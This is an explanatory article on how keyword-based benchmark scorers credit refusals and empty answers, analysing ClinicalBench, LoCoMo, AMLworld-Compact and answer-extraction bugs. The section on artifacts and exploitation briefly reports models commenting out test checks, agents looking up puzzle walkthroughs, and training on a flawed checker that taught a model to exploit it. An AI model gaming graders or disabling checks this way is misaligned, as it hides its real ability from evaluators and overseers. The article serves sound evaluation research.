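# How keyword-based scoring in language-model benchmarks can reward refusals and inflate accuracy

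## How does a benchmark turn a model's text into a score?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks together with a method for scoring a model's responses. Developers use benchmarks to compare systems and track progress, and the results inform decisions about which systems to deploy. Many tasks call for a free-text answer, and a simple way to score one is to search it for words that a correct answer should contain. This is called keyword-based scoring. The expected words can also appear in a reply that doesn't answer the question. A refusal, or a stock phrase such as "No relevant records found", may then count as correct, so a system that can't do the tasks can still get a respectable average score.

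Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters*. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some ability. In their example, GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match with the recorded answer. A benchmark has items (the individual questions), a reference answer for each item (the answer the benchmark's creators recorded as correct), a scorer (the program, model or person that marks each output) and an average of the marks.

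*Custom Scorers*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software Inspect, includes the source code of a very simple scorer. If the question is "What is the capital of France?", the reference answer is "Paris" and a model replies "The capital is Paris.", the program changes both the reply and the reference answer to lower case, finds "paris" in the reply and records a C for correct. A later step converts each C to 1.0 and each I, for incorrect, to 0.0, and the mean of those numbers is the model's accuracy. Because the program checks only whether the reply contains the reference answer, regardless of what the reply means, "I am unable to discuss Paris" would also score 1.0.

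### The main kinds of scorer

Exact match is the strictest scoring method. *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension benchmark, strips out punctuation and articles and then gives credit only if the prediction is identical to one of the recorded answers. If the only recorded answer is "Paris", "It is Paris" gets no credit. Human answers matched only 77.0% of the time, and the mismatches came mostly from inessential phrases ("monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough") rather than disagreement about the answer. Bean and colleagues still found that exact match was the most common metric, with 81.3% of the benchmarks using it for at least some of their scoring.

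Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit in such cases. It ignores word order and compares two proportions: precision $P$, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall $R$, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. The score is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model answers "movement of the monsoon trough", the answer has four words once the article is removed, and two of them match. Precision is therefore $P = 2/4$, recall is $R = 2/2$, and $F_1 = (2 \times 0.5 \times 1)/1.5 \approx 0.67$. Human answers on *SQuAD* reached 86.8% by this measure. However, $F_1$ gives credit for shared words regardless of meaning, so "not Paris" also scores 0.67 against the reference "Paris".

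A substring or keyword rule gives full credit whenever the expected word or phrase occurs anywhere in the output, as the Paris program does. Such rules can be fairly elaborate. In *Beyond Similarity Search*, an October 2026 test of systems that answer questions from a collection of filings, an answer passes only if it contains every required name and at least one topical keyword, mentions no forbidden name and, where the reference includes citations, gives at least one of them correctly. But a keyword search ignores whether a statement affirms or denies something. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), Zhu, Jin and colleagues therefore tell designers to handle negations such as "not", and to guard against replies that list every possible answer. Short keywords are even riskier. The letters "no" occur inside "not", "know" and "cannot", so a plain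 substring search for "no" gives credit to "I do not know".

Pattern extraction isolates the answer before comparing it. One scorer in UK AISI's *Standard Scorers* is for prompts that tell the model to end with "ANSWER:" and its choice. The scorer extracts the letter after the colon and compares only that with the reference, so a stray letter earlier in the reply doesn't affect the score. A model that knows the answer but ignores the format gets no credit. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, ran 36 models on 15 tasks and found that Llama-3 70B broke the required format in more than 60% of its answers to open-form mathematics questions. Its measured accuracy on those questions was 30.4 points lower than when a grader compared meanings, and nearly all of the shortfall came from answers the pattern could not find.

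A model judge is a language model prompted to mark another system's output. It receives the question, the output and either the reference answer or some marking guidance, and returns a verdict. It can accept "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" for "Paris", which a word search cannot do. Inspect's default template, as UK AISI describes it, has the judge write "GRADE: C" or "GRADE: I", and a pattern then extracts the letter. Bean and colleagues reviewed papers published up to 2024 and found that 17.1% of benchmarks used a judge at least in part. Judges have since become common. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, says a language model often does the automated marking. Judges also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites judges that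 approved empty replies.

A person can also read the output and mark it. Human marking is the usual standard for checking the other methods, but it is slow. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had 11 people make 3,212 judgements, found that these agreed with a large model's labels 97.5% of the time, and used the model's labels for the rest of the study. Experts can also disagree. In *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), three physicians marked 100 pairs of answers, and their agreement was 0.413 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

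### Why keyword rules remain common

The most obvious reason to score answers with a program instead of a language model is cost. *Matter to Mechanism* (2026), a benchmark of research hypotheses about materials and batteries, estimates that judging 2,645 hypotheses with a language model costs about $150 to $400 per run. Its programmatic scorer takes under 90 seconds on an ordinary processor. That difference determines how often a team can re-score its system as it makes changes.

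The other advantage of a keyword rule is that it gives the same marks each time it is run on the same outputs, whereas a judge model's marks may change with the model version or from one call to the next. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, uses rules for this reason, citing earlier findings that average scores vary noticeably with the choice of judge. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), a study of cancer-treatment decisions, adds that each verdict of its rule-based scorer can be traced to a specific field or threshold, so a clinician who disagrees can see where the mark came from.

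These advantages are real, but they don't show that the scores are correct. A rule that wrongly accepts a refusal will accept the same refusal every time the benchmark is run.

### False credit and false denial

Suppose an item is the question "Did the town rebuild the bridge after the flood?" The reference answer is "No", and the keyword rule gives credit to any output that contains the word "no". Four systems reply as follows.

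| Output | Answers correctly? | Contains "no"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the town never rebuilt it." | Yes | Yes | Credit, rightly |
| "No relevant records found." | No | Yes | False credit |
| "The town left it in ruins." | Yes | No | False denial |
| (empty) | No | No | No credit, rightly |

False credit is a mark given to an output that does not answer the item correctly, and false denial is a mark withheld from one that does. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) calls these "over-acceptance" and "over-rejection", while much of the literature calls them false positives and false negatives. Both differ from a fault in the reference answer, which *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) counts separately as a benchmark error. If the town did in fact rebuild the bridge, the reference answer is wrong, and changing the scorer would not fix the item.

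The second and fourth outputs are null responses, which contain no information about the item. A null response may be an empty string, a constant sentence that the system returns to every question, or a template refusal, which is a fixed sentence that the system returns when it has no answer. ("Refusal" is broader here than in the International Network's guidance, which uses the word only for cases where safeguards stop a model from answering.) Empty replies are easier to catch. Inspect's text-matching scorers mark an empty output incorrect and, according to UK AISI, record "no_response" as the reason. A template refusal is not empty, so the scorer runs the word search on it as it would on any other sentence.

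The two errors have separate rates, and each is a conditional probability:

$$\alpha = P(\text{credit} \mid \text{output not correct}), \qquad \beta = P(\text{no credit} \mid \text{output correct})$$

In the table, both are 1/2. The average mark is also 1/2, which happens to be the true share of correct answers, so you can't tell from the average that two of the four marks are wrong.

Usually the errors do not cancel so neatly. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, the expected score is

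$$E[\text{score}] = (1-\beta)\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive this in slightly different notation for model judges, but it holds for any scorer that marks answers right or wrong. Their example uses $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.1$. With these values, a system with no correct answers would score 30% on average, and a perfect one would score 90%. Expected scores are too high for any system whose true accuracy is below 75% and too low for any system above it. Differences between systems also shrink. Two systems with true accuracies of 20% and 70% would score 42% and 72% on average, reducing a 50-point gap to 30 points.

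That calculation assumes $\alpha$ is the same for every system, which is often untrue with keyword rules. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which occur regardless of what the output says, from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the output, such as its format or a word in it. False credit for "No relevant records found" is systematic because it depends on the word "No". On items whose reference is "no", a system that always returns that sentence has an $\alpha$ of 1, while a system that words its mistakes differently may have an $\alpha$ near 0 under the same rule. An error rate measured on one system's outputs therefore may not apply to another's.

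A rule-based scorer can also lean towards rejecting right answers. In the mathematics figures that Gupta and Joshi collect, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based checkers accept are right, but the checkers accept only 86% to 93% of right answers on average. A system is much less likely to produce the right number by accident than the word "no".

### Artifacts, exploitation and contamination

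An evaluator artifact is a score, or a difference between scores, that comes from the scoring method and not from what the system can do. It can arise without anyone intending it. For example, a benchmark rule that looks for "no" can match the message "No relevant records found", which a programmer wrote to tell users that their search returned nothing.

Exploitation is different because the gap in the scorer shapes the model's output. Hamin and Edelman call this "grader gaming" in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In one of their examples, models got code past its tests by commenting out the checks. They use "solution contamination" for cases where a model obtains information that reveals the solution, as when agents searched the internet for walkthroughs of the security puzzles they were meant to solve. The more familiar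 kind of contamination happens earlier, when test questions leak into a model's training data and raise its score above what it would get on unseen questions.

According to NIST's *Background* to the same work, it matters to a measurement that a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. A more practical test for exploitation is whether the output would have been the same under a different scorer, as a template refusal would. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Keeping the questions secret protects against leaked answers, but it doesn't fix a scoring rule that accepts "No relevant records found".

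If a flawed scorer is later used to supply training rewards, the model can learn to exploit its errors. Gupta and Joshi report a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the checker wrongly rewarded responses containing "python". Training with this checker cut the model's true success rate to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when training with a clean checker.

### From marks to a headline score

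Most comparisons between systems rest on a headline score, the single average over all items. When the items fall into categories, that average is a weighted sum of the category scores:

$$S = \sum_c w_c\, s_c$$

Here $s_c$ is the score on category $c$, and $w_c$ is that category's share of the items.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions: 30 yes/no items whose reference answer is "no", 20 that ask for a date and 50 that ask for a name. One system returns "No relevant records found" every time. Under a keyword rule, the "No" matches the reference answer to the yes/no items, so the system scores 1 on that category and 0 on the others. Its overall score is $S = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.30$. A second system answers a quarter of the items in every category correctly and gets no false credit, so it scores 0.25, lower than the system that answered nothing.

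The weights, which the designer chooses, also affect the ranking. If 10 of the 100 items had been "no" items instead of 30, the first system would have scored 0.10 with the same outputs. The second would still have scored 0.25, so the ranking would have reversed.

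## How did a system that answered nothing score 27.2% on a clinical benchmark?

A real medical benchmark has rewarded refusals much like the invented one, in which a stock refusal scored 0.30. ClinicalBench, which Stinard described in May 2026, contains 400 questions about the hospital records of 43 patients. One system in the study replied "No relevant knowledge graph edges found" to more than 98% of them, yet scored 27.2% under the benchmark's keyword rule. Claude Opus 4.6, the study's main model, scored only 21.8% under the same rule when it answered without retrieving anything from the records.

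Medical notes often mention a problem that the patient doesn't have, or may not have, as in "denies chest pain", "mother had breast cancer" or "possible pneumonia". A search program that ignores the surrounding words can pass the wrong fact to a language model. To prevent this, Stinard built a system that extracts findings from the notes and stores them in a knowledge graph, a database in which each fact is a link, or edge, between two entries. Every edge has a label such as present, absent, possible or family history. ClinicalBench tests whether this approach helps, using nine categories of question that depend on these distinctions.

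Stinard gave the same model different evidence and compared the answers. In one condition the model had no retrieved evidence. In others it received passages from the notes, edges from the graph, or all of a patient's notes at once. The best-scoring version, the routed system, sorted each question by type, then searched the graph in a way that suited that type. It scored 68.5% when it was given the correct type and 60.2% when it had to guess the type from the question's wording. Another condition, C7, used no language model to answer. A program looked up the edges that matched the question and returned them unchanged.

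C7 found no data for 98% of the questions, even though the graph held 3,943 edges linked to clinical facts about these patients. Stinard doesn't explain why the lookup failed so often, and concludes that structured data can't answer clinical questions without a model to reason over it. But C7 hardly tests that conclusion if it rarely finds any data. The result looks more like a fault in matching questions to the graph, which is easier to miss with a score of 27.2% than it would have been with 0%.

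### Where the 27.2% came from

The table gives each category's score, in percent, under the keyword rule, along with some of the words the rule searches for.

| Category | Items | Some of the keywords | C7 | Model alone | Routed system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 110 | no, denies, absent, negative | 99.1 | 44.5 | 81.8 |
| Current state | 50 | current, active, present | 0 | 26.0 | 70.0 |
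| Historical | 50 | was, former, resolved, history | 0 | 6.0 | 60.0 |
| Uncertainty | 40 | possible, suspected, may, likely | 0 | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| Sequence | 40 | first, then, before | 0 | 7.5 | 62.5 |
| Family history | 30 | (not given) | 0 | 3.3 | 56.7 |
| Duration | 30 | (not given) | 0 | 33.3 | 63.3 |
| Change | 30 | added, removed, discontinued | 0 | 10.0 | 96.7 |
| Conditional | 20 | if, pending, depending | 0 | 0 | 45.0 |
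| All items | 400 | | 27.2 | 21.8 | 68.5 |

C7's template contains only one of these words, "No", and C7 got credit in only one category, negation. It scored 99.1% there, or 109 of 110 items. Stinard doesn't say what happened on the other item. Among the systems that read the records, the highest negation score was 92.7%, from a version of the routed system that also had the patient's full notes.

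The headline score follows directly:

$$S = \frac{109}{400} = 0.2725$$

If the benchmark had averaged the nine category scores instead, so that every category counted equally, the same responses from C7 would have scored 99.1/9, or 11.0%. C7's actual score of 27.2% is almost exactly negation's share of the questions, which is 27.5%.

Stinard also reports results on smaller sets of questions, chosen for other reasons. The paper doesn't include C7's results on these sets, but they can be calculated from its category scores.

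| Questions scored | Negation items among them | C7's score |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 110 | 27.25% |
| 362, without the change category and eight faulty items | 110 | 30.1% |
| 240, the four categories used for a comparison with discharge summaries | 110 | 45.4% |
| 122, from the three categories that need evidence from several admissions | 0 | 0% |

The same useless outputs could therefore score from 0% to 45.4% within a single study. The template's wording matters just as much. "Nothing relevant found" contains none of the listed keywords and would presumably have scored 0%. "No current edges found" adds a current-state keyword, and if that had also earned credit on those 50 items, C7 would have reached almost 40%.

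Stinard noticed the problem. The main results table shows a dagger in place of C7's accuracy, with a note that the system is "semantically 0%", and the raw 27.2% appears only in an appendix. (At most seven of C7's outputs differed from the template, and the paper doesn't describe them.) But omitting one number doesn't fix the rule, which Stinard also used to score every other system in the table.

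### What the keyword rule checks

The scorer first deletes any retrieved evidence that the system copied into the start of its answer. It then searches for whole words. The next step depends on the category.

For uncertainty, family history and conditional questions, the program marks any answer correct if it contains one of the category's keywords, without comparing it to the reference answer. For example, "She will have surgery if the scan is clear" would get full credit on a conditional question because it contains "if", even if the right answer is that the patient should take antibiotics if a fever returns. These three categories make up 90 of the 400 questions.

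For current-state and historical questions, the rule again checks only for a keyword, not whether the answer affirms or denies the condition. Stinard's example is "NOT FOUND IN CURRENT RECORDS", which passes when the reference is "currently active" because both contain "current". Such wording could well occur in practice, because on current-state questions the routed system's search step writes "Not Found" for any condition missing from the graph, and the model receives that text before it answers. Stinard doesn't count how many answers earned credit this way.

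The rule doesn't check direction on negation questions either, and it doesn't link the negative word to the disease in question. Medical text processing has long had tools that make this link. *Negation detection in Swedish clinical text* describes how one of them, NegEx, starts from a chosen finding in a sentence and decides whether that finding is negated. In "Extremities showed no cyanoses", the finding is cyanosis and "no" applies to it. NegEx also has a list of phrases that look like negations and aren't. C7's template contains no finding, so a check of this kind would have had nothing to mark as negated. The scorer had no negation detector, although the system under test did. Stinard's own graph-building software uses an extension of NegEx to label findings and does it well, with an F1 of 0.970 for absent ones.

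A doctor who writes "no pneumonia" has considered the diagnosis and rejected it, but software that returns "no edges found" may have missed pneumonia that is there. The empty result is therefore not a fair answer to "Does the patient have pneumonia?", even when the patient doesn't have it. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a later benchmark of chart review, separates the two cases by offering "No" and "Indeterminate: Lack of Data" as different verdicts.

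### The abstention gate

ClinicalBench's scorer went through three versions. Version 0 searched for strings of letters and version 1 for whole words. Under version 1, a model could still earn credit by replying that there was "insufficient information in the notes", because words in such refusals matched the keywords. Version 2, which produced all the scores above, added an abstention gate, which identifies refusals and marks them separately. The gate marks an answer incorrect if it contains a phrase such as "cannot determine", "not mentioned" or "insufficient evidence", unless the answer also contains a phrase that makes a clinical claim, such as "patient does not" or "denies".

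Under version 2, the model alone fell from about 50% to 21.8%, and the routed system fell from about 76% to 68.5%. Stinard attributes the difference to refusals, which are more common when the model has no evidence. That is plausible, but version 2 also began to require ordering words in sequence answers and change words in change answers. It also dropped a rule that had guaranteed at least half marks to duration answers with a matching keyword. Without a breakdown, we can't tell how much of the fall came from the gate.

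Version 2 also nearly doubled the routed system's apparent lead over the model alone, from about 26 points under version 1 to 46.8. A gate that fixes a real scoring error can thus greatly change the comparison between systems, because one system refuses far more often than the other.

Stinard doesn't explain why C7's template got past the gate. The paper gives only examples of the abstention phrases, and the template contains none of them. It also contains neither of the two sample clinical claims that would exempt an answer. My best guess is that the list was built from the ways language models decline to answer, and nobody added a message that a programmer had written for an empty search. "NOT FOUND IN CURRENT RECORDS" may get through for the same reason. This is easy to check because the scorer's code and C7's marked outputs are both public.

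### What other scorers made of the same systems

Stinard had two other kinds of scorer mark the model alone and the routed system.

| Scorer | Questions | Model alone | Routed system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule, version 2 | 400 | 21.8% | 68.5% | +46.8 |
| Model judge | 400 | 28.5% | 57.0% | +28.5 |
| Two outside physicians | 50 | 24.0% | 46.0% | +22.0 |

The routed system leads on all three, but the size of its lead varies by a factor of two. The keyword rule and the judge marked the same 800 answers, so the 18-point difference between the gains they gave comes entirely from the marking. The judge scored the model alone higher than the keyword rule did, often by crediting cautious answers that lacked the keywords. It scored the routed system lower, since that system's partial answers had passed the keyword rule by containing matching words. The judge was not neutral, because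 it was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written the answers.

The physicians' figure counts an answer as correct only if both outside physicians called it fully correct. Only the routed system passed on 15 of the 50 questions, and only the model alone passed on 4, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 31.5 points for the routed system's gain. The gain is 30.0 points by the senior physician's marks and 2.0 by those of the other physician, a resident. The resident accepted 65 of the 100 answers, while the senior physician accepted 39. If approval from either physician is enough, the gain is 10.0 points. Stinard estimates that the resident's marks could not reliably have revealed a gain of less than about 22 points, so they don't show that the system is useless, but they do leave its true advantage very uncertain.

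The 22-point result became the study's main result only after the fact. The original main result was a 39.5-point gain in keyword score on the 362-question set, with the routed system guessing each question's type. External reviewers objected that the author had built the system, generated the reference answers and helped mark the outputs.

### Too strict, or too lenient?

In a separate audit, Stinard, an emergency physician, marked both systems' answers to 120 of the questions without knowing which system had written which. The keyword rule agreed with these marks on 54.2% of the 240 answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.18. The rule gave no credit to 97 answers that Stinard accepted (40.4%) and gave credit to 13 that Stinard rejected (5.4%).

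The physician accepted 164 answers and the rule accepted 79. These totals must include partly correct answers, because the paper's category figures don't otherwise add up to them. If only fully correct answers count, the physician's total drops to 108. Much of the rule's strictness therefore applies to partly correct answers, which a benchmark designer might reasonably want to deny full credit.

Even so, the audit is good evidence that a keyword rule can wrongly deny credit more often than it wrongly gives it. On conditional questions, the rule gave the model alone 0%, while the physician judged 60% of the answers fully correct. On family history questions, the rule gave it 0% and the physician 50%. The audit is much weaker evidence about refusals like C7's, because it included none of C7's outputs and only 10 of its 240 answers were to negation questions.

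The audit also found faults in the reference answers, rating 56% of them less than fully correct. Software had generated most of the answers and made systematic mistakes. For example, it treated "history of CHF" (congestive heart failure) as a resolved condition, when doctors normally use the phrase for a chronic illness. In the change category, every reference answer the physician checked was defective, largely because the software had confused drugs given in hospital with drugs prescribed at discharge.

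By the paper's category figures, these bad references could have caused at most 54 of the 97 false denials, or 56%. The other 43 were on uncertainty, family history and conditional questions, where the program never reads the reference. Stinard traces 63% to bad references, which is too high as a causal claim and is probably the share of false denials on questions whose reference was also defective. Where the reference was correct, the rule agreed with the physician 64.2% of the time, so even if every reference were repaired, the two would still disagree on about a third of the marks.

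### Does the scorer's bias cancel out?

Stinard argues that errors like these matter less for comparisons. The same model wrote both sets of answers and the same rule marked them against the same references, so "any per-answer evaluator bias cancels" when one score is subtracted from the other. But an appendix to the same paper contradicts this. The routed system tends to repeat the category's keyword, as in "Current state: ...", while the model alone tends to write "insufficient information", so the rule favours the routed system even when neither answer is right.

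Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, sets out exactly when the bias cancels. Take the true accuracy $\theta$, false-credit rate $\alpha$ and false-denial rate $\beta$ separately for each system $j$. On average the scorer over-marks that system by

$$b_j = \alpha_j(1-\theta_j) - \beta_j\theta_j$$

which is negative if false denials outweigh false credit. With 1 for the routed system and 0 for the model alone,

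$$\text{measured gain} - \text{true gain} = b_1 - b_0$$

So the bias cancels only if the scorer over-marks or under-marks both systems by the same amount. Using the same scorer doesn't guarantee that. Even equal error rates don't guarantee it, because a more accurate system has more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to gain from. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, works out that case, and in the notation used here the result is

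$$\text{measured gain} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\times\text{true gain}$$

The factor in brackets is what shrank the 50-point gap to 30 points in the earlier example. It can't be greater than 1, so if the gain measured by the keyword rule is larger than the true gain, the rule's error rates must differ between the two systems.

The 120 audited questions make it possible to check this on identical answers.

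| Marks on the 120 audited questions | Model alone | Routed system | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 10.8% | 55.0% | +44.2 |
| Physician, fully correct only | 27.5% | 62.5% | +35.0 |
| Physician, partly correct included | 52.5% | 84.2% | +31.7 |

By the physician's stricter standard, the rule scores the model alone 16.7 points too low and the routed system only 7.5 points too low, so it overstates the gain from routing by 9.2 points. If partly correct answers count, the overstatement is 12.5 points.

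Stinard doesn't discuss a complication in the category figures. Change questions, which ask what is different between two hospital stays, account for 15 of the 120. The rule passed all 15 of the routed system's answers to them, but the physician called none fully correct, since an answer can name the right drugs and still get the comparison wrong. Without those 15 questions, the gain is 36.2 points under the rule and, under the physician's grading, 41.0 by the stricter standard and 32.4 by the looser one. The rule therefore understates the gain by the stricter standard and overstates it by the looser one, by less than five points each time. So outside the change category, the rule's errors on the two systems roughly offset each other in this sample, but they may not for another pair of systems.

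Other studies have found that the offset can fail badly. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, and compared how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. An automatic scorer did well overall, with an F1 of 0.916 against a language-model rater. But on 300 matched cases, it measured a 9.3-point difference between two of the prompts, while the rater measured 2.3. Schultzberg calculates an example in which a judge recognises 90% of one system's good answers but 87% of an improved system's, so a true gain of 2 points appears as a loss of 0.25. Marking more questions would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this error.

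It is also unsafe to measure a scorer's error rates on one system and use them to correct another's score. Fiedler (2026) tried this in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* with two models on university-level biology questions. On a scale from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect), one judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for the other's. Using the same correction for both models in that subject could rank the worse one first with high confidence.

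On ClinicalBench, the model alone got credit for 87 answers, 49 of them to negation questions. The audit covered only five of the 110 negation questions. The rule passed two of the model's five answers, but the physician found none fully correct. If all 110 followed the same pattern, false credit would be raising the score of the model alone and hiding part of the routed system's advantage, but five questions are far too few to tell.

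## In what other ways can an empty or irrelevant answer earn credit?

ClinicalBench's rule gave C7 credit because a refusal happened to contain the word "No" and the rule ignored what the word referred to. Other scoring rules have different defects that also give credit to empty or irrelevant answers. Some accept every possible reply, whatever its wording.

### An empty or missing reference

The keyword rule in the Paris example comes down to one line:

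```
credit if reference in output
```

If the reference is an empty string, every output gets credit, including "I don't know" and an empty reply. A text search for an empty string always succeeds because there are no characters to find.

An empty or irrelevant answer can also earn credit when a data file has no answer for some items and the program fills the gap with an empty string. In the AutoMem blog post *We Found Bugs in Our Own Benchmarks (The Real Numbers Are Better)*, developer Jack Arturo describes testing AutoMem, software that gives AI assistants a long-term memory, on LoCoMo, a benchmark of 1,986 questions about ten conversations. LoCoMo's data has no answer field for the Category 5 questions, so Arturo's scorer compared each reply in that category with an empty string, and the category score was 100%.

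Category 5 has 446 questions, so a system that returned nothing would have scored at least 22.5% on the benchmark. The bug added only about one point to AutoMem's headline score, because 427 of its 446 answers still passed when Arturo had a model judge mark the category. An error like this can therefore be very hard to notice in a good system's score.

Even one point can matter when systems are close. AutoMem's announced score was 90.53%, above the previous record of 88.24%, but its corrected score on the full benchmark is 87.56%. Arturo blames the Category 5 bug for the inflated figure, although the bug accounts for only about one point of the three-point drop. The post still claims a narrow lead over the record, based on a subset of 233 questions that excludes Category 5. In the full run, AutoMem scored 85.2% on the other four categories (1,312 of 1,540).

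Rules that use a list of words have a similar weakness. If missing data leaves the list empty, a rule that requires all of the words accepts any output, even a wrong one, because no required word is absent, while a rule that requires at least one of the words rejects every output, even a correct one.

When a scorer looks for the answer inside the reference, rather than the reference inside the answer, an empty answer always matches. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of systems that weigh retrieved facts against a model's own knowledge, accepts an answer if it occurs inside one of the recorded names, so "Lincoln" matches "Abraham Lincoln". This rule would also accept an empty answer on every item, but the study counts abstentions separately, which should keep empty answers out of this test.

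### A condition that applies to only some verdicts

Some scoring rules require evidence for one verdict but not for the other. Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) found such a rule in their own scoring in *AMLworld-Compact*. Their benchmark tests whether language models can spot money laundering in synthetic bank transfers. A model reads a description of a group of transfers and decides whether a transaction is illicit or benign.

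The study also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had considered the evidence. Three checks looked for features of the transfers, names of laundering patterns and structural markers of those patterns. A fourth compared the final answer with the reference. The check for markers worked roughly like this:

```
pass if output is not empty
        and (verdict == "benign" or marker_types >= 2)
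```

The answer "Nothing looks unusual here. Verdict: benign" passes this check without citing anything. The exception also lets a model pass when it labels an illicit transfer benign without looking for markers of laundering. The exception may have seemed reasonable because a benign transfer need not show any of these markers.

Nitarach and colleagues applied the checks to 1,000 reasoning traces from seven models, and 538 passed all three text checks but failed the answer check. When the researchers required two types of marker whatever the verdict, the number fell only to 533. All five traces that dropped out had called an illicit transaction benign. The exception for benign verdicts probably made so little difference because a trace also had to pass the other two text checks. If the marker rule had been the only check, every non-empty benign verdict would have passed.

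Missing references also caused 97 of the 538 failures. In these cases the verdict was right, but the dataset recorded no laundering pattern to compare with the model's. AutoMem's scorer had treated a missing reference as a pass. If every illicit case with no recorded pattern is left out, 421 of 760 traces pass under the original rule and 417 under the tighter one.

Repairing the exception left a larger problem. Under the tighter rule, 84.5% of traces with a correct verdict passed the text checks, but so did 56.2% of those with an incorrect one. A model can name several laundering patterns, mention their markers and still reach the wrong conclusion. (The authors chose the sample to include many errors of each kind, so these percentages don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in general.)

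The scorer for the verdicts themselves treats a missing prediction as "benign". Two thirds of the 3,753 transactions in the larger of the benchmark's two sets are benign, so a system that returned nothing would score 66.7% on simple accuracy. The study avoids this by reporting precision and recall for illicit transactions, which give no credit to a system that returns nothing. Missing predictions can still help a little, because they can't count as false alarms. Qwen3.5-27B returned nothing for 38.7% of the cases in one run, mostly because the input was too long for its settings.

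The same measures also reward the opposite constant answer. A program that calls every transaction illicit finds all the illicit ones, and its $F_1$ on this set is 50.0%. The seven language models scored between 40.7% and 50.6%. Nitarach and colleagues report this baseline themselves, along with its score on the full test data, where only 0.12% of transactions are illicit. The constant answer's $F_1$ on the full data is 0.246%, and the models score at most about 0.25%.

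### A fallback pattern that catches ordinary words

When a multiple-choice reply lacks the "ANSWER:" marker that a scorer expects, some scorers fall back on a looser search for any capital letter standing alone:

```
letter = first match of \b([A-Z])\b in output
credit if letter == reference
```

The `\b` marks the edge of a word, but "I" and "A" are one-letter words that often begin replies.

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied how benchmark scores change when a model runs inside a framework, which is software that manages its prompts and intermediate steps. One test compared frameworks on questions with two options, A and B. The models' answers averaged one character with CrewAI and 765 characters with OpenAI's Agents SDK. Some of the Agents SDK answers began with phrases like "I can determine that", and the scorer read the pronoun "I" as option I.

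This helped create an apparent gap of 48 percentage points between the two frameworks. When Gringras restricted the search to the letters A to E, the gap fell to 15 points, which the paper attributes to response formatting.

Neither option here was labelled I, so the bug must have denied credit to right answers. On a benchmark with enough options to include I, it would also give false credit. MMLU-Pro, for example, has ten choices, A to J. If its correct answers were spread evenly over those letters, a system that always replied "I cannot answer this question" would get credit on a tenth of the items under this rule.

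The repaired pattern would still count "A definite answer isn't possible" as a choice of A, because the sentence's first word is also a valid option. On a two-option test with balanced answers, a system that always returned this sentence would score 50%, the same as one that guessed.

Gringras found the error by reading raw outputs next to their scores. The study's robustness analysis, a specification curve, had missed it. A specification curve repeats a calculation under many combinations of reasonable choices to see whether the conclusion holds. The main version used 18 combinations and a broader one used 384. The 18 varied which benchmarks and models to include and how to treat unreadable answers, but none of those choices affects which letter the program extracts. An "I" would not have counted as unreadable, because the program had found a letter.

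The main experiment did not have the bug because its extractor accepted only letters that were options for the item. Gringras wrote the faulty extractor later and under more time pressure. An extractor can also pick the wrong valid letter, because some models discuss several options before choosing. The main extractor therefore used the last answer marker in a reply instead of the first, which raised Llama 4's measured accuracy on a test of social bias from 76.7% to 93.0%.

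### Partial credit and words copied from the question

A designer who wants to reward incomplete answers may set a minimum mark for any answer that seems to be on the right subject:

```
score = max(0.5, overlap(output, reference)) if any keyword in output
        else 0
```

An early version of ClinicalBench's scorer had such a floor for questions about duration. Suppose the question is how long a patient took a drug, and the keywords are "days", "months" and "years". "I can't tell how many months" earns half marks. A system that mentions a unit of time in every reply, and is right on a share $\theta$ of the items, scores at least

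$$0.5 + 0.5\,\theta$$

if right answers get full marks. With no right answers it would score 50%, and with 40% right it would score 70%. A more cautious system that also gets 40% right, but leaves the rest blank, would score 40%.

Word overlap can reward an irrelevant answer even without a floor, because a reference written as a full sentence usually repeats much of the question. In an invented example, the question is "In which year was the old stone bridge rebuilt?" and the reference is "The old stone bridge was rebuilt in 1954." The table shows the word-overlap $F_1$ for four replies, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation as *SQuAD* does.

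| Output | Precision | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1954" | 1/1 | 1/7 | 0.25 |
| "In which year was the old stone bridge rebuilt?" | 6/8 | 6/7 | 0.80 |
| "I don't know in which year the old stone bridge was rebuilt." | 6/11 | 6/7 | 0.67 |
| "The old stone bridge was rebuilt in 1854." | 6/7 | 6/7 | 0.86 |

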